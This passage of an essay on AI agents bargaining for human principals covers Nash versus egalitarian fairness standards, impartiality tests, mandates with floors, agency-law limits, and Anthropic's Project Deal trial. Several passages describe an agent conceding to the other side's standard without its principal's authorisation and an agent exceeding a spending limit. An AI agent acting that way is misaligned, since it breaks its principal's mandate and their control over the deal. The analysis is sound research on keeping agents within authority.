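A's principal cannot show that the Nash solution is right and the egalitarian one wrong. Both standards treat the two sides alike, and each principal favours the one that gives it more. If both insist on their own standard, neither gets anything, so it seems reasonable for each to move towards the other. They could, for example, agree on the midpoint, a split of 41.7 and 58.3 hours, where each gives up 8.3 hours.

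Stastny and colleagues hold a version of this view. They expect principals to be reasonable enough not to insist on outcomes that no impartial standard supports, and argue that the risk of failure gives principals a reason to let their agents use standards besides the principals' own favourite. Negotiation theory also offers some support. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe the field's long-standing advice to combine high concern for oneself with high concern for the other side. They add that researchers designing an AI negotiator can now choose how much weight to put on its own gain, the joint gain and the counterpart's satisfaction.

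*Authenticity in Negotiations* criticises the rules for lawyers for letting a zealous advocate assume that justice is being done as long as the other side is well represented. That assumption seems doubtful for AI agents, because people with a weaker model got worse prices in Anthropic's trial.

Meeting partway rewards extreme positions. If A declared itself utilitarian and claimed all 100 hours, its share at the midpoint with an egalitarian B would rise from 41.7 hours to 66.7. B might also refuse to move from its own standard. The argument for meeting partway concerns what the two principals owe each other, so it gives A's principal a reason to authorise a compromise, but A still needs that authorisation before making one.

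### Demands that no impartial standard supports

Even a principal who accepts this argument need not accommodate every demand. In the game from the first section, with payoffs of (15, 10) or (1, 11), B might insist on the outcome that gives it 11. An impartial welfare function does not depend on which player gets which payoff, so it must rate (1, 11) the same as (11, 1). But both players do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1), so any impartial function that ranks an outcome higher when both players gain from it must rank (15, 10) above (1, 11).

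By the same reasoning, A can test B's demand without a list of standards. A swaps the two sides' gains under the demand and checks whether some available deal would give both sides more than these swapped gains. If one would, no impartial welfare function favours the demand. In the computing example, a demand by B for 80 hours means gains of 20 for A and 40 for B. Swapped, these are 40 for A and 20 for B, and an even split of the hours gives both sides more, at 50 and 25. The demand therefore fails. The largest demand by B that passes is the egalitarian one, for 66.7 hours. Every claim by A passes, up to the utilitarian claim of all 100 hours.

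The filter has two weak points:

- **Lotteries.** An egalitarian B could not defend taking the 11 outright, but it could defend a one-in-three chance of (1, 11), since both players would then expect 10.3.
- **Units.** The test compares A's gains with B's, so misstated utilities can defeat it. If B claimed that an hour was worth 2 to it instead of 0.5, the utilitarian standard would give it as many hours as it can use. That is 80, so its demand for 80 hours would pass.

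Failing the test also does not mean that refusing benefits A's principal. If B will never accept less than 80 hours, the principal loses 20 hours by refusing, and gains only if the refusal discourages such demands later.

### What flexibility costs

An agent that is open to two standards ends up using the one a rigid partner prefers, so partners gain by being rigid or seeming so. In the computing example, B only has to convince A that B will give in with a probability below two thirds. Suppose B would accept the Nash split, which gives it a gain of 25, but could get 33.3 by posing as an egalitarian. If A gives way with probability r and there is no deal otherwise, posing gives B an expected gain of 33.3r. B therefore has no reason to pose if it knows that A will insist at least a quarter of the time. But by insisting a quarter of the time, A also loses a quarter of its deals with sincere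 egalitarians who hold firm.

Stastny and colleagues prove that some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable. Under the payoff limit described earlier, a Nash-following A and an egalitarian B that both keep to their equilibrium policies can gain at most 33.3 and 25 respectively, which leaves 16.7 hours unused. An agent that exceeds this limit with partners who hold a range of standards has left its equilibrium policy, so a partner can exploit it. Agents can also fall far below the limit in a repeated game, where two agents that permanently punish any deviation can each end up with no more than the payoff a hostile partner could hold them to.

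### Setting the standards and a floor in advance

A principal can decide beforehand how much of this risk to take by giving A a list of permitted standards and a floor, the smallest share A may accept. The table compares four such mandates. It assumes that A opens with its Nash claim and, if the mandate allows, adopts B's standard as soon as A recognises it. Entries are A's hours.

| A's mandate | Nash B | Egalitarian B that holds firm | Egalitarian B that would give in | B that holds out for 80 |
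|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash only | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Nash or egalitarian, floor of 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Nash or egalitarian, floor of 40 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Accept anything | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20 |

The floor of 40 hours cancels the permission to be egalitarian, so that mandate has exactly the same effect as the Nash-only one. A principal may want this if it thinks most egalitarians will give in, and letting B verify the floor may even persuade some of them to. But if B's principal uses the same tactic and sets a floor of 66.7 hours, the two floors add up to 106.7 and no deal is possible.

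A floor should also be a rule instead of a fixed number. If A finds 20 hours elsewhere, its egalitarian share rises to 46.7 hours, and a floor of 33.3 hours no longer protects A. The rule "never less than the egalitarian share" would adjust automatically, and for A it has the same effect as the impartiality filter.

Agency law already allows such mandates. Under the American Law Institute's text, conduct that would otherwise be disloyal is permissible if the principal consents to it. The consent may cover a whole type of transaction, but the agent must first disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgement. A developer that offers a setting called "be fair" has disclosed very little, so it should also show the principal that with this setting A might accept 33.3 hours where it could have held out for 50.

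Riedl and Desai illustrate a limit with an agent who must get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if it has doubts about the post. If it spends $150, it exceeds its authority and may have to pay the extra $50 itself. A program can't pay, so something has to stop it before it agrees to a price over the limit.

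Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a checking layer that could do this. It tests each message an agent sends against the rules of the negotiation before the counterparty receives it. One property they want is that no party ends up worse off than it would be without a deal. That would be a weak guarantee for A, since even one hour is better than none, but a principal's floor could be a stricter rule of the same kind. In trials with two language models, the layer made outcomes less variable. However, it could not detect whether A had conceded too readily above the floor.

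Principals should probably state mandates in numbers. In Project Deal, sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set. After Anthropic's researchers controlled for those prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on what sellers got or what buyers paid.

### Asking the principal

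No mandate covers every situation, and an agent can also stop and ask its principal. *Governing AI Agents* gives the example of AutoGPT, an early AI agent that sought its user's consent before acting. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when an instruction is truly ambiguous, but its constitution for Claude also lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault.

A should ask its principal when the answer could change its claim and enough is at stake to justify the interruption. Suppose q is 0.75. If the principal values all hours equally, A should insist, because insisting yields 37.5 hours on average and accepting yields 33.3. If the principal's utility is √x, A should accept, because insisting is better only when q is above 0.82. If A doesn't know which kind of principal it serves, it should ask before risking a one-in-four chance of getting no hours. If the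 negotiation were over a single hour, the average difference would be two and a half minutes of computing time, and A should decide without asking.

When the agent asks the principal whether to accept an offer, it has to say which standard B seems to follow, how likely B is to give in, and what each reply would lead to, so that the principal can judge. "B has made a fair offer, shall I accept?" leaves out all three. If the agent includes them, the principal's answer can serve as a mandate for similar negotiations.

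People may want more control than is good for their results. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, summarise *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with more than 200 participants. By their account, people preferred an AI advisor that left decisions to them but did better with a delegate that negotiated for them.

### A marketplace run by agents

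Project Deal shows what can happen when principals have no say during the bargaining. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then traded without consulting anyone, which Anthropic's researchers say is not how people should deploy agents in the real world. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard identical to one its recipient already owned.

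The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants did not know which model represented them or which run would count. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

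Participants saw the results of all four runs before rating them, yet hardly noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the run with Haiku.

The trial did not test fairness standards, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models. But if people overlook a worse price even when they can see the alternatives, they are unlikely to notice that an agent has adopted the other side's standard. A principal's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that its agent was loyal. The agent should report which standard it used and what result its own standard would have produced.

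### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

Another option is to leave the first deal in place and let a neutral party look for improvements. Yang and Nyarko tested this with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a new agreement, which took effect only if both accepted.

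People's willingness to share information depends on timing. A buyer who needs the domain urgently will hide the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline and may learn that the seller wants a quick sale too.

Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 among people who received no proposal. Some of that difference may come from the attention people received in an interview or the appeal of a "win-win" offer, since the comparison group had neither. Satisfaction was also self-reported, so the study does not measure how much the new terms were worth.

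The proposal left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It added terms that few pairs had included, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. The method therefore finds value that the parties missed but rarely changes how they divide the main item. If A and B had settled on 33.3 and 66.7 hours, a mediator might discover that A can run its jobs at night and B needs the daytime, but it would not reopen the split. It also could not help if A claimed 50 hours and B 66.7, because there would be no first deal to improve.

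A principal can authorise this step with little risk, because its agent can always keep the original deal. Conflicting standards also do less harm at this stage. If the mediator found 12 extra hours, the Nash solution would divide them 6/6 and the egalitarian solution 4/8, but the parties would lose only those 12 hours if they failed to agree.

Confidentiality needs more care. Terms that favour a quick sale reveal that someone wanted one, which could matter if the same parties bargain again. If the mediator counted as an agent of both sides, the American Law Institute's rules would also require it to tell each principal anything it knew that would affect that principal's judgement, unless the principal had made clear it did not want to know. Both principals would have to waive that right before the interviews began.
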